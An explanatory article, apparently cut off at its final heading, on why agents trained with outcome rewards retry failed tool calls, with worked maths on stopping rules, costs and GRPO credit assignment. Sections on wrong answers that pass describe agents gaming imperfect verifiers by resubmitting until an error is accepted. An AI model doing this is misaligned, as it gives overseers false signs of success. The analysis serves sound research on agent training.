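# Retry spamming in AI agents trained on outcome rewards, and the design of action budgets

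## What retry spamming is and how agents are trained

Retry spamming is a habit that an AI agent can pick up in training. The agent keeps retrying a failed step, making little use of what the failures showed, until an attempt passes or the run reaches its limit. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. Each action takes time and costs money, and repeating some of them, such as a payment or a database entry, does damage. Good agents also retry, so the habit is hard to define. Researchers have no settled name for it and use "blind retries", "retry loops" and tool overuse, which only partly overlap in meaning.

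### One run, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent for the average yearly rainfall in a city over ten years. The agent calls a search tool with the city's name and the word "rainfall", then calls another tool to fetch one of the results, a weather service's page that contains a table. The agent writes a short program to average one column and sends it to a code runner, which returns an error because the table has no column called "rain". The agent corrects the column name, sends the program again and answers with the number it returns.

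Every request to something outside the model is an action, or tool call. This run has four of them, and the second program is a retry. The full record, from the user's question to the answer, is the trajectory, which many papers call a rollout. The harness, ordinary software around the model, carries out each call and adds the call and its result to the text that the model reads before it chooses again. A wasted call therefore adds to what the model has to read at every later turn. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents to make fewer calls, measured a mid-sized model that received about 13,000 tokens (word fragments) of tool results per question. The model processed about 104,000 tokens of context, because it reread earlier material at every turn.

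After the run, a verifier checks whether the agent did the task. For the rainfall question, the verifier can be a program that compares the answer with a stored one. For a coding task, it is usually a set of tests, and sometimes another model acting as judge. The result becomes the outcome reward, a single score that is typically 1 or 0. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), defines the reward more generally, with one term for completing the task and another for progress at single steps. A pure outcome reward has no term for steps, so neither the failed program nor the successful search changes the reward by itself.

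### How a group of runs becomes a training signal

Many developers train agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The method lets the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each run gets an advantage, a number for how far it scored above or below its group. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues give,

advantage = (reward of the run − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

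Take four invented runs at the rainfall question:

| Run | Actions | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | right | 1 | +1 |
| B | 15, of which 11 are nearly the same search | right | 1 | +1 |
| C | 2 | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| D | 20, then stopped at the limit | none | 0 | −1 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in runs A and B, and less likely to write what it wrote in C and D. GRPO limits how far one update can move the model. If all four runs had passed, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

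*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), an analysis of why tool use can decay during training, explains that every token the model generated in a run receives the same advantage, while the text that tools returned serves only as context. (The variant in that paper gives runs with more turns more weight in the group average, but the rule is the same.) The eleven near-identical searches in run B therefore each get +1, the same as the call that fetched the table. A sensible search in run C gets −1. Run D's repeats also get −1, so the update favours repetition only in runs that pass. The formula does not distinguish A from B, and as long as one more attempt adds some chance of passing, the outcome reward gives the agent no reason to stop.

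### Three behaviours that look alike

When a log shows a failed call followed by another call to the same tool, the agent may have been recovering from a temporary fault, using informed trial and error, or spamming.

Recovery is the simplest case. A server times out, the agent sends the identical request again, and the request works. Repeating the same arguments is a good sign in this case. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test in which actions failed at random 15% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated an action immediately after a timeout in 71.8% of cases. GPT-OSS 20B never did. It mistook timeouts for real errors, dropped correct hypotheses and had to search again, so retrying too little also wasted actions.

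The log of a single recovery does not show whether the agent recognised a temporary fault or retries every failed call. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about tests that inject faults at random, where indiscriminate retrying looks like robustness if the fault happens to vanish by the next call. It therefore fixes in advance what each task allows. In some tasks a retry can succeed, in others the agent must switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest no tool path works and the agent should give up and report the problem. An agent that recovers well repeats a call once or twice and then changes course, while one that spams keeps retrying in all three settings.

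*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) argues that retrying works for brief outages but is a poor match for outdated context, a changed data format or a plausible wrong result. In its benchmark, with a single recovery attempt allowed, a system that matched its response to the fault completed 94.0% of tasks, against 85.3% for a system that could only retry. Retrying after a timeout can also repeat an action, because the tool may have done its work before the connection dropped. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) accepts a retry as justified only if the agent has proof that the first call did not run, or a key that guarantees a repeat will have no second effect. Some retries come from the software around the model, such as a plugin for Google's agent framework that retries a failed tool up to three times, as *Same Error, Different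 Recovery* (2026) notes. A count of the model's own retries has to exclude those.

In informed trial and error, each attempt uses the last result. In the rainfall program, for example, the agent changed a column name after an error showed that the column was missing. The signs are arguments that change in response to the error and results that contain new information. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which proposes a reward for useful calls, models a good agent as one that rewrites its query after a search fails. An exact repeat can also be informed, as when a programmer or a coding agent runs the same test after every edit. *WebCoder* (2026), a study of agents that build web pages, therefore counts a repeated call as redundant only if no call in between modified anything.

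Some evidence suggests that agents solve more tasks by using information from failed attempts than by simply making more attempts. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent that sometimes began a run with the strategy from an earlier failed run at the same task, the output of the failed tests, and an instruction to criticise that strategy and write a new one. The trained agent solved 73% of the training problems. The best rival training method reached 64%, and the starting model solved only 69% at least once when given 2,048 attempts at each problem. The method also samples strategies more randomly than usual, so reflection on failures explains only part of the improvement. The reflection also takes place between separate runs, whereas a retrying agent makes its attempts within a single run.

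When an agent spams retries, its arguments barely change, its results repeat, and the run often ends at its limit. Ye and colleagues turn these signs into a rule that a program can apply. They count a call as a near-duplicate of an earlier one if it goes to the same tool, its argument tokens overlap with the earlier call's by at least 80%, and its result overlaps with some earlier result by at least 90%. Overlap is the share of all distinct tokens in the two sets that appear in both. If at least the last three calls of a run are near-duplicates, they say the run ended in a tail repetition loop. In one run that they labelled call by call, only 5 of 20 calls advanced the task. A link to the table that the agent needed appeared in the search results at six steps, but the agent never opened it and hit the limit of 20 calls without answering.

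An outcome reward gives a wasteful run the same score as an efficient one if both reach the correct answer. Ye and colleagues show a larger model that took 15 calls to reach a correct answer, although its second call had already fetched the right page. Seven of the next nine calls searched again for an identifier the model had already found. Three later calls were small programs that searched the same data for the right field name. The labelling model marked these three as removable because one better program would have been enough, but a reader could fairly call them trial and error. After training that penalised calls, the same model took 3 calls on this task.

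### Loops that no reward taught

Repetition alone does not prove that an agent learned to spam, because language models repeat themselves for other reasons. One is temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so the same text leads to the same continuation.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied looping in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They counted a response as looping if some string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the open reasoning models they tested looped at low temperature, and looping fell as temperature rose. A small model trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model looped in 4%. Their explanation is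 that models often find it hard to learn which step makes progress but easy to learn to go back. Suppose the training examples go forward 70% of the time and back 30%, but the model cannot tell which of five ways forward is right. It spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so it goes back every time. These loops consist of repeated text rather than tool calls, but the same mechanism could operate on actions.

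Direct evidence of repeated actions comes from diffusion language models, which fill in many masked words at once, whereas ordinary models write from left to right. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) defines a retry loop as the same action for more than three steps in a row and finds such loops significantly more often in diffusion-model agents than in ordinary ones. In *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?*, Qiu, Mower and colleagues (2026) count each repetition as a retry, so six identical actions in a row make five retries, and four rounds of the same two alternating actions make three. One of their agents examined the same desk five times before picking up the pencil on it. Another kept opening and closing a fridge, which the first paper's definition would miss because the actions alternate. Lower temperature gave more retries in 21 of 24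 comparisons. Qiu and colleagues did no reward training. They trace the loops to the order in which these models fill in words. The model first fills in the parts it is most confident about, and the action it has just taken is easy to fill in again because it is already in the context.

Ordinary models also copy their failed calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured how likely six small models were to write a failed call again, before and after the harness had recorded the call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the rise came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of what was in the error message. When one of these models chose its actions freely under greedy decoding, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of an earlier failure. Deleting the failed call from the record raised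 this to 80%, because the model's input was then the same as before and it made the same choice. The largest model has 1.7 billion parameters and the copying weakened with size, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

The set-up also affects how often bigger models repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash repeated at least one call exactly in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks when it planned one step at a time. When it planned the whole task in advance, the share fell to 1.9% on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other.

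Even repetition that appears during reward training may not come from the incentive. Chen and colleagues found that without a term holding the model close to its starting version, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, as the repetition rate passed 80%. Runs with four or more identical calls earned no reward, so the model had no incentive to repeat itself. To attribute a habit to the outcome reward, one would want to compare the same model before and after training, at the same temperature and in the same harness. The 15-call run above does not meet that standard. Ye and colleagues suspect the training objective, but their evaluation used greedy decoding, which can produce loops on its own.

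### Action budgets

Repeated calls use the same resources whatever causes them, and developers restrain them with an action budget, which is any rule that limits the actions in a run or ties the reward to how many the agent takes. A hard cap stops the run after a fixed number of actions, or a fixed amount of time or text. A reward adjustment subtracts from the reward for each action, or adds to it for runs that succeed with fewer actions, so run A in the example above would then score higher than run B. With a stated budget, developers tell the agent in its instructions how many actions it may use and leave it to plan accordingly.

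## Why another attempt pays when only the outcome is rewarded

Suppose an agent makes several attempts at a task. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.2 this gives 0.20 with one attempt, 0.67 with five and 0.89 with ten. One more attempt matters only if the first k have all failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^k. When p is 0.2, the sixth attempt adds 0.066 and the eleventh adds 0.021. The gain shrinks but never becomes negative. If attempts carry no penalty, the best policy is to continue until one succeeds or the run reaches its limit.

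This policy wastes few attempts on tasks that the agent can do. With p = 0.2 and a limit of 50 attempts, the agent needs five on average. On a task it cannot do at all, it makes all 50.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, prove a related theorem about models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In their set-up, a model needs K successful steps. At each turn it can write filler, stop and answer, or try a step, which works with probability p. They conclude that if the reward ignores length, no policy with a finite expected number of steps is optimal. This doesn't hold if the model can tell which steps have worked, because it could then stop at its K-th success, after K/p tries on average, and still succeed every time. Even then, stopping before success is never better than continuing, and extra steps after success don't lower the reward.

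Zhai and colleagues also measured how much reasoning was unnecessary by cutting correct responses short and forcing the model to answer at once. Across four models and two sets of maths problems, the models on average did not need the last 61% to 93% of their steps. This is consistent with a reward that does not penalise extra steps, but the study had no comparison model trained with a length penalty, so it does not isolate the cause.

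The derivation also assumes that an extra attempt cannot do harm. An agent that keeps editing working code may break it, and an agent with 20 actions for a task of several steps may use up actions that later steps need. In those cases, some retries lower the expected reward even without an explicit penalty.

### When a sensible agent stops

Let a success add 1 to the agent's total and each attempt subtract c. If the agent knows the probability p that an attempt succeeds, and p is constant, another attempt gains p − c on average, so the agent should continue whenever p exceeds c. The agent learns nothing about p from a failure, so if the first attempt was worth making, the hundredth is too.

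Usually the agent does not know p, and every failure is evidence that p is low. Suppose it starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A task with success probability p produces n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Averaging p over all its possible values, weighted by that probability, gives

estimate of p after n failures = 1/(n + 2).

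The estimate is 1/2 before the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. If c = 0.1, the estimate equals c after eight failures, so the ninth attempt breaks even. If that fails too, the estimate falls to 1/11 and the agent should stop.

The same assumptions show how far this policy is from the one an outcome reward favours. In the table, the agent stops at its first success or when it reaches the limit.

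| Limit on attempts | Chance of success | Average attempts made | Chance of success minus cost, at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 2.7 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2.8 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3.6 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.53 |

An outcome reward depends only on the chance of success, which keeps rising as the limit on attempts increases. Once each attempt carries a penalty, the best limit is eight or nine attempts.

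The agent can find this stopping point by looking one attempt ahead. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of success, so an attempt that isn't worth its penalty now won't become worthwhile after another failure. This shortcut fails when a failed attempt can improve the next one, because it leaves out what *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a 2026 paper on when an agent should stop working on a problem and escalate it, calls the option value of continuing. The paper's full rule compares the penalty for escalating now with the penalty for one more step plus the expected penalty of the best decision after that. Suppose each call carries a penalty of 0.1. The first call can't complete the task but lists a table's column names, and the second then succeeds with probability 0.9. An agent looking only one step ahead would refuse the first call, even though the two calls together have an expected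 net value of 0.7.

A sensible agent therefore retries only while the expected benefit of another attempt, including the value of what it would learn, exceeds the cost. Attempts beyond that point are waste, even if one of them happens to pass. The number of attempts worth making depends on the cost and the prior. With the uniform prior and c = 0.01, the next attempt breaks even after 98 failures. If c stays at 0.1 but the agent starts from a more pessimistic prior with an average of 0.2, such as Beta(1, 4), the next attempt breaks even after five.

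### Attempts that depend on one another

The success formula holds for a single task, and it greatly overestimates the success rate when p is an average over tasks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a coding agent up to 250 separate runs at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. One run per issue solved 15.9% of them, five runs solved 29.6% and 250 runs solved 56%. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each run, five runs would have solved 58% and 250 would have solved almost all of them.

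*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains the gap. On each task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. But some tasks have such a small p that they stay unsolved after many attempts, and these come to account for most of the average failure rate. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Ten attempts then leave 9% of tasks unsolved, compared with 0.1% if every task had p = 0.5. A failure is therefore some evidence that the task is a hard one.

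Repeated attempts with a cheap model can still solve more issues for less money than a single attempt with an expensive one. In the same work, Brown and colleagues compared five runs of their cheap model with single runs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in 2024. The five runs solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total. GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and Claude solved 26.7% for $51.

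Attempts within one run can also affect each other directly, because the record of a failure stays in the model's context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives the first attempt a success probability p₀ and every later one a lower probability p₁, so that

probability of success within k attempts = p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)^(k−1)].

One commercial coding agent solved 76.1% of issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6%. Yang chose p₁ = 0.113 to make the formula fit the 81.2%, so the match is little evidence for the formula. Differences in task difficulty could also explain the gap between 81.2% and 98.6%. Yang also reports an agent that made fresh attempts with no shared record, and its success rate rose only from 33.2% to 49.5% over five attempts, when independence predicts 86.7%. This undermines Yang's estimate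 that clearing the context before each retry would solve 21% more tasks, because that estimate treats fresh attempts as independent.

In extreme cases, the dependence between attempts determines whether a retry makes sense. If a tool always returns the same result for the same input, repeating a failed call exactly has no chance of working. If exactly one of eight column names is right and the agent never tries the same name twice, its chance of success rises from 1/8 to 1/7 after the first failure and reaches certainty at the eighth attempt. Both agents would show a string of failures in the log, so those failures alone don't show whether another attempt is worthwhile.

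### A discount factor as a hidden price

Discounting is a standard way to make late success worth less in reinforcement learning. It multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step between an action and the end of the run. In the rainfall example, run A took 4 actions and run B took 15, and both earned a reward of 1. With γ = 0.95, the first action would receive credit of 0.86 in run A but only 0.49 in run B.

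Discounting gives the agent a reason to succeed quickly because it shrinks the reward for later success, but unlike a penalty per attempt, it takes nothing away for failure. An agent gets zero whether it gives up or keeps failing, so continuing is never worse than stopping, even on a hopeless task. With a success probability of p = 0.2 per attempt and a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an unlimited series of attempts has an expected reward of 0.83, compared with 1 without discounting.

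Nearly all frameworks for training language models omit even this mild penalty by setting γ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). In *GEM*, a set of training environments for agents, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual way of applying GRPO to agents treats the whole run as one action, which fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly. Using a different method, they trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "higher" or "lower". With lower values of γ, the model used fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 turns of binary search, in which each guess halves the remaining range.

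On harder tasks, discounting can also penalize useful turns. *ProCredit* (2026), which proposes a way to assign credit to individual turns, calls this effect a "length tax". With γ = 0.95, its runs were 9% shorter than GRPO's for one model and 20% shorter for a larger one. Setting γ to 1 removed most of that difference and raised task scores by about 3, 10 and 13 points at three model sizes. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, discounting shortened written reasoning without reducing average accuracy. The researchers had excluded every discount that lowered accuracy in training, then picked the remaining one with the shortest responses. Stronger discounting did reduce accuracy.

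### When wrong answers pass

So far, a pass has meant that the task was done. Real verifiers make mistakes, and extra attempts give those mistakes more chances to occur. Let f be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. On a task the agent cannot solve, every answer is wrong, so if the verifier checks k different answers and its errors are independent,

probability that a wrong answer passes = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

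With f = 0.02, this probability is 18% after 10 attempts and 64% after 50. An outcome reward gives the agent the same incentive to keep trying as it would have on a task it can solve.

Even an exact repeat of a failed attempt can earn the reward if the verifier is inconsistent. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that did not always give the same verdict on the same solution. With such a suite, code that failed once might pass when resubmitted unchanged.

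The calculation applies only if the final verifier, which sets the reward, checks every attempt. This happens when the agent can run the grading tests itself, or can submit repeatedly and see whether it passed. Often the agent instead checks its 50 attempts with tests it wrote and submits one answer at the end. Suppose its own tests accept 2% of wrong answers, and the final verifier accepts 30% of the wrong answers that pass those tests. After 50 attempts, the agent has a 64% chance of finding a wrong answer that its own tests accept, but only a 19% chance of being rewarded for it. More attempts cannot raise that second chance above 30%. Training still produces several submissions per task, because the developer runs each task several times. If eight runs each submit one wrong answer and f is 0.02, there is a 15% chance that at least one passes, and the update then reinforces what that run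 did.

When tasks vary in difficulty, retries also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Easy tasks pass early, so later attempts fall mostly on hard tasks, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. For example, if the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers (f = 0.02), about 7% of accepted answers are wrong on tasks where 20% of attempts are correct (p = 0.2), compared with 66% on tasks where 1% are correct (p = 0.01).

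*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; earlier titled "Inference Scaling fLaws") models when an agent should stop retrying. For Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems, it classes 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. The probability that a task is easy therefore falls from 58% to 17% after one rejection and to 3% after two. The first attempt has a 56% chance of yielding a correct solution and an 11% chance of yielding a wrong one that the tests accept. On a third attempt, after two rejections, the chance of a correct solution is 15% and the chance of an accepted wrong one is 21%. If an accepted error does as much harm as a correct solution does good, the agent should stop after two attempts,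 even if computing is free.

Their experiments support this. They drew 200 solutions per problem from each model and used a larger set of tests to check which accepted solutions were correct. When the harm from accepting a wrong solution was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the harm was set lower, the best number was much higher for some models. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and were writing short functions, so the exact numbers may not apply to current agents.

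A correct answer among the attempts is also of little use if nobody can pick it out. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at a set of maths problems from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When a vote among the answers or a learned scoring model had to choose one, the share answered correctly rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%.

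The trainer can't see this problem from outcome rewards. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) note in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training objective is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, so accepted answers count equally whether they are right or wrong. They work out when acceptance rises while correctness falls, and produced that pattern in a language model. They also prove that a monitor can't detect accepted errors from the training record alone and needs separate information about correctness, such as audits of some accepted answers.

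### Costs missing from the reward

The cost c in the stopping rule includes things that a reward of 1 or 0 omits. Every attempt costs money, and attempts made one after another add time. If a test suite takes 30 seconds, running it 50 times in a row takes 25 minutes.

The money cost also grows during a run, because the model rereads its context at every turn. If each turn adds t tokens, the model reads t tokens at the first turn, 2t at the second and so on. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) adds these up:

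total input over n turns = t × n(n + 1)/2.

At 500 tokens per turn, 20 turns total 105,000 tokens and 40 turns total 410,000, so doubling the turns roughly quadruples the total. The number of turns can vary this much by chance. In *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026), the same agent took between 7 and 18 turns on the same task. By the formula, the longest run would reread six times as much text as the shortest.

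Providers partly offset this growth with caching. They store the processed form of text the model has already read and typically charge a tenth of the normal input price, or less, to reuse it. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) reconstructed the costs of 600 coding-agent runs and estimated that 98.6% of input tokens could come from the cache. Ignoring the cache would overstate the cost about sevenfold. Caching lowers the price of each reread token, but the number of tokens still grows quadratically. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), and the average size of tool outputs accounted for 4%. The paper does not show that agents could have solved as many tasks in fewer turns.

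Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured the same growth in benchmark runs and in real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Rereading cached context rose from 13% of the cost of the shortest runs to 53% of the cost of the longest in one collection, and from 30% to 73% in the other. Among runs with similar amounts of context, those with more tool calls cost between 1.6 and 26 times as much. At the price the paper lists for Claude Opus 5.5, one call with 100,000 tokens of cached context costs 2.2 cents before the model reads or writes anything new. A retry that returns a long error log costs more, both when the log arrives and at every later turn. In a run examined in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), rereading was a steady baseline cost, and the expensive turns brought in new material, such as test output.

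If the penalty rises with each attempt, the agent should stop much sooner. With the uniform prior and a constant penalty of 0.02, the 49th attempt breaks even. If the penalty is 0.02 for the first attempt, 0.04 for the second and so on, the agent should stop after six failures. A retry late in a long run therefore needs a better chance of success to be worthwhile than one near the start.

Some attempts also do damage that a later success cannot undo. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) score a series of tool choices according to whether the agent can recover from a mistake. A single bad choice fails the whole series if one wrong call is irreversible, such as a call with administrator rights that exposes data. If the agent can recover by trying again, they allow a looser score, which requires the agent to eventually make a suitable choice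 without making an unsafe call first.

An ordinary outcome reward is looser than either because it can be 1 even after an unsafe call. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm, 50 attempts have a 39% chance of causing it at least once. The stopping rule should include the expected harm in the cost of an attempt. If the harm would cancel out the value of 20 successes, a 1% risk of it adds 0.2 to the cost of every attempt, so an attempt that already costs 0.1 needs a success probability above 0.3. A verifier that inspects the final state of a database can detect a duplicate entry and withhold the reward, but it will miss an email that the agent sent twice unless it was also designed to check the outbox.

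## How training assigns credit to failed attempts

Training only raises or lowers the probability of text that the model has already produced. The agent does not decide to retry because it has worked out that an outcome reward does not penalize extra attempts. GRPO gives a whole run one advantage, so whether retrying becomes a habit depends on the kind of run in which the retries occur.

### Errors inside successful runs

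*rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on training models to solve maths problems with Python, tracked coding errors in runs that ended with the right answer. Under GRPO with a plain outcome reward, the share of tool calls with errors fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B. The report attributes the plateau to the outcome reward, which does not penalise errors in a run that ends correctly.

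Outcome training can raise or lower the share of runs with at least one failed call. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after such training in six combinations of model and environment, and this share rose in four and fell in two. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 30.0% to 38.4% on maths problems with a code tool, but fell from 27.0% to 18.3% in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In all six combinations, failed calls and their error messages took up a larger share of the context after training.

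The text of a failed call makes later success less likely. Wang and colleagues stopped ALFWorld runs partway, inserted one to three failed turns that left the game unchanged, and let the agent continue with the same number of actions left. Success fell 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than when they inserted neutral turns of the same length. A failed call therefore slightly lowers the expected outcome reward, even if it does no other damage.

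### Does training reward repetition on balance?

Bad actions occur in failed runs too, often more frequently than in successful ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, argue that outcome rewards should therefore discourage them. Suppose the agent takes an action in a fraction q of its runs, and the action raises the probability of failure by r. If one leaves out the division by the standard deviation and counts runs without the action as zero,

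expected advantage of the action = −q(1 − q)r.

With q = 0.5 and r = 0.1, this is −0.025. Whether training discourages or reinforces retries depends on the sign of r. Training should discourage a repeat that makes failure more likely. A repeat with no effect on the outcome has r = 0, so the update leaves its probability unchanged on average. If repeats occasionally turn a failing run into a success, r is negative and training reinforces them, however many are wasted.

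In ALFWorld, Liu and colleagues found more repeated actions in failed runs than in successful ones, so the formula predicts a decline in repetition, but repetition did not decline. They took situations in which the model had repeated an action and sampled its choice ten times in each. The share of situations in which it repeated itself in five of the ten trials grew during training.

They attribute this to similarity between situations. Each turn of an agent's run looks much like the one before, and the agent chooses from a small set of actions. When Liu and colleagues trained a model for one step on a single situation and action, the probabilities of actions in other situations also shifted, most strongly for the same action. Reinforcing a useful first search can therefore make an almost identical second search more likely, even if the second has a negative advantage. The experiment shows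 that this spillover exists, but not that it accounts for all the repetition that remained. The correction is also weak when the agent already repeats itself in most runs, because q(1 − q) is largest at q = 0.5. With r = 0.1, the correction falls from 0.025 at q = 0.5 to 0.009 when the agent repeats itself in 90% of runs.

### When tool calls receive negative credit in total

Training can also penalize good retries because retries are associated with failure. Suppose the first call works in 80% of runs, and all of those runs pass. In the other 20%, the call fails, the agent retries, and half of the runs pass. The average reward is 0.9 across all runs but 0.5 across runs with a retry. The retry therefore gets an average credit of −0.4, before division by the standard deviation, even though giving up would have scored 0. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes the same problem for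 reasoning, where training can suppress valid steps just because they occur in runs that fail.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* works out how these credits add up. It counts tool tokens, which are the tokens the model writes to make a call, such as the code it sends to a Python runner. Tool credit is the sum of the advantages on all tool tokens, divided by the number of tokens the model generated in the group. In the version of GRPO that the paper studies, a run's reward enters the group average once for every turn in the run. Let M⁺ and M⁻ be the total number of turns in correct and wrong runs, and N the number of generated tokens. For a group with both correct and wrong runs,

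tool credit = (√(M⁺M⁻) ÷ N) × (tool tokens per turn in correct runs − tool tokens per turn in wrong runs).

The first factor is always positive, so the credit is negative exactly when wrong runs contain more tool tokens per turn than correct ones, even if most runs are correct.

Take two correct runs with 2 turns each and two wrong runs with 6 turns each:

| | Correct runs | Wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
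| Total turns | 4 | 12 |
| Tool tokens per turn | 20 | 30 |
| Total tool tokens | 80 | 360 |
| Advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Tool tokens × advantage | +139 | −208 |

Only 4 of the 16 turns belong to correct runs, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which give the two advantages. Summed over all tool tokens, the advantages total about −69 before division by N, although half the runs were correct. If each run counted once in the average, as in the rainfall example, the advantages would be +1 and −1 and the sum would be −280. The sign would then depend on the number of tool tokens per run, so long wrong runs would more easily make the total negative.

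The tool credit also depends on how training averages over tokens. Suppose every turn in the example contains 100 generated tokens, so that N is 1,600. Token averaging gives every token the same weight, so a wrong run of 600 tokens counts three times as much as a correct run of 200. The tool credit is then −69 ÷ 1,600, or −0.043. If each run had equal weight, the correct runs would contribute more, and the same runs and advantages would give a credit of +0.087.

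### Worse calls without fewer calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on DAPO-Math, a set of competition maths problems, with eight runs per problem. The model could write and run Python. Its accuracy on test problems peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference model that used no tools.

| Average over training steps | 1–200 | 201–500 |
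|---|---|---|
| Runs that used a tool | 67.8% | 72.1% |
| Calls that executed successfully | 69.4% | 48.4% |
| Calls per correct run | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Calls per wrong run | 1.13 | 2.03 |

The model used its tool about as often as before, but far fewer of its calls worked. Tool credit was negative in 80.8% of training batches. It would have been negative in 8.2% if each run had been weighted equally. In 73.6% of batches, token averaging turned a positive total negative.

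Failed calls also led to more calls. At step 500, the model made another call in the next turn 89.4% of the time when its first call had failed, and 11.9% of the time when it had succeeded. The median run continued for 2,048 tokens after a failed first call and 107 after a successful one. Much of this is sensible, since an agent whose code has worked can usually answer. But if the final answer is wrong, a retry that fixed the code gets the same negative advantage as the call that crashed.

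The same pattern held for other models on problems from the MATH dataset. Retry rates were higher in wrong runs than in correct ones for all four models tested, at 60.6% versus 36.0% for the 3B model and 88.7% versus 50.9% for Llama-3.2-1B. These figures show only an association, since hard problems cause both more failed calls and more wrong answers.

A negative total also does not necessarily make calls rarer, because an update shifts probability between the options the agent has at a given point. In the example with the 80% success rate, a retry gets about −0.4 but giving up would get about −0.9, so the retry can still become more likely relative to giving up. During the training run, calls per wrong run nearly doubled while the total credit was mostly negative. Negative credit may have contributed to the decline in the quality of the calls, but one training run is not enough to establish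 that.

In another experiment in the paper, tool use nearly disappeared. The researchers trained a 1.5B model on MATH with ReTool, an existing method, again using an outcome reward. Over the first 100 steps, only 1.5% of runs used a tool, while accuracy on the training problems improved. This is close to call-count collapse, in which an agent stops using its tools altogether. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder case, in which roughly 20–35% of runs used tools throughout GRPO training. Outcome rewards can therefore suppress tool use as well as inflate it, depending on which runs contain the calls and how the trainer averages over them.

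### Corrections to the credit for calls

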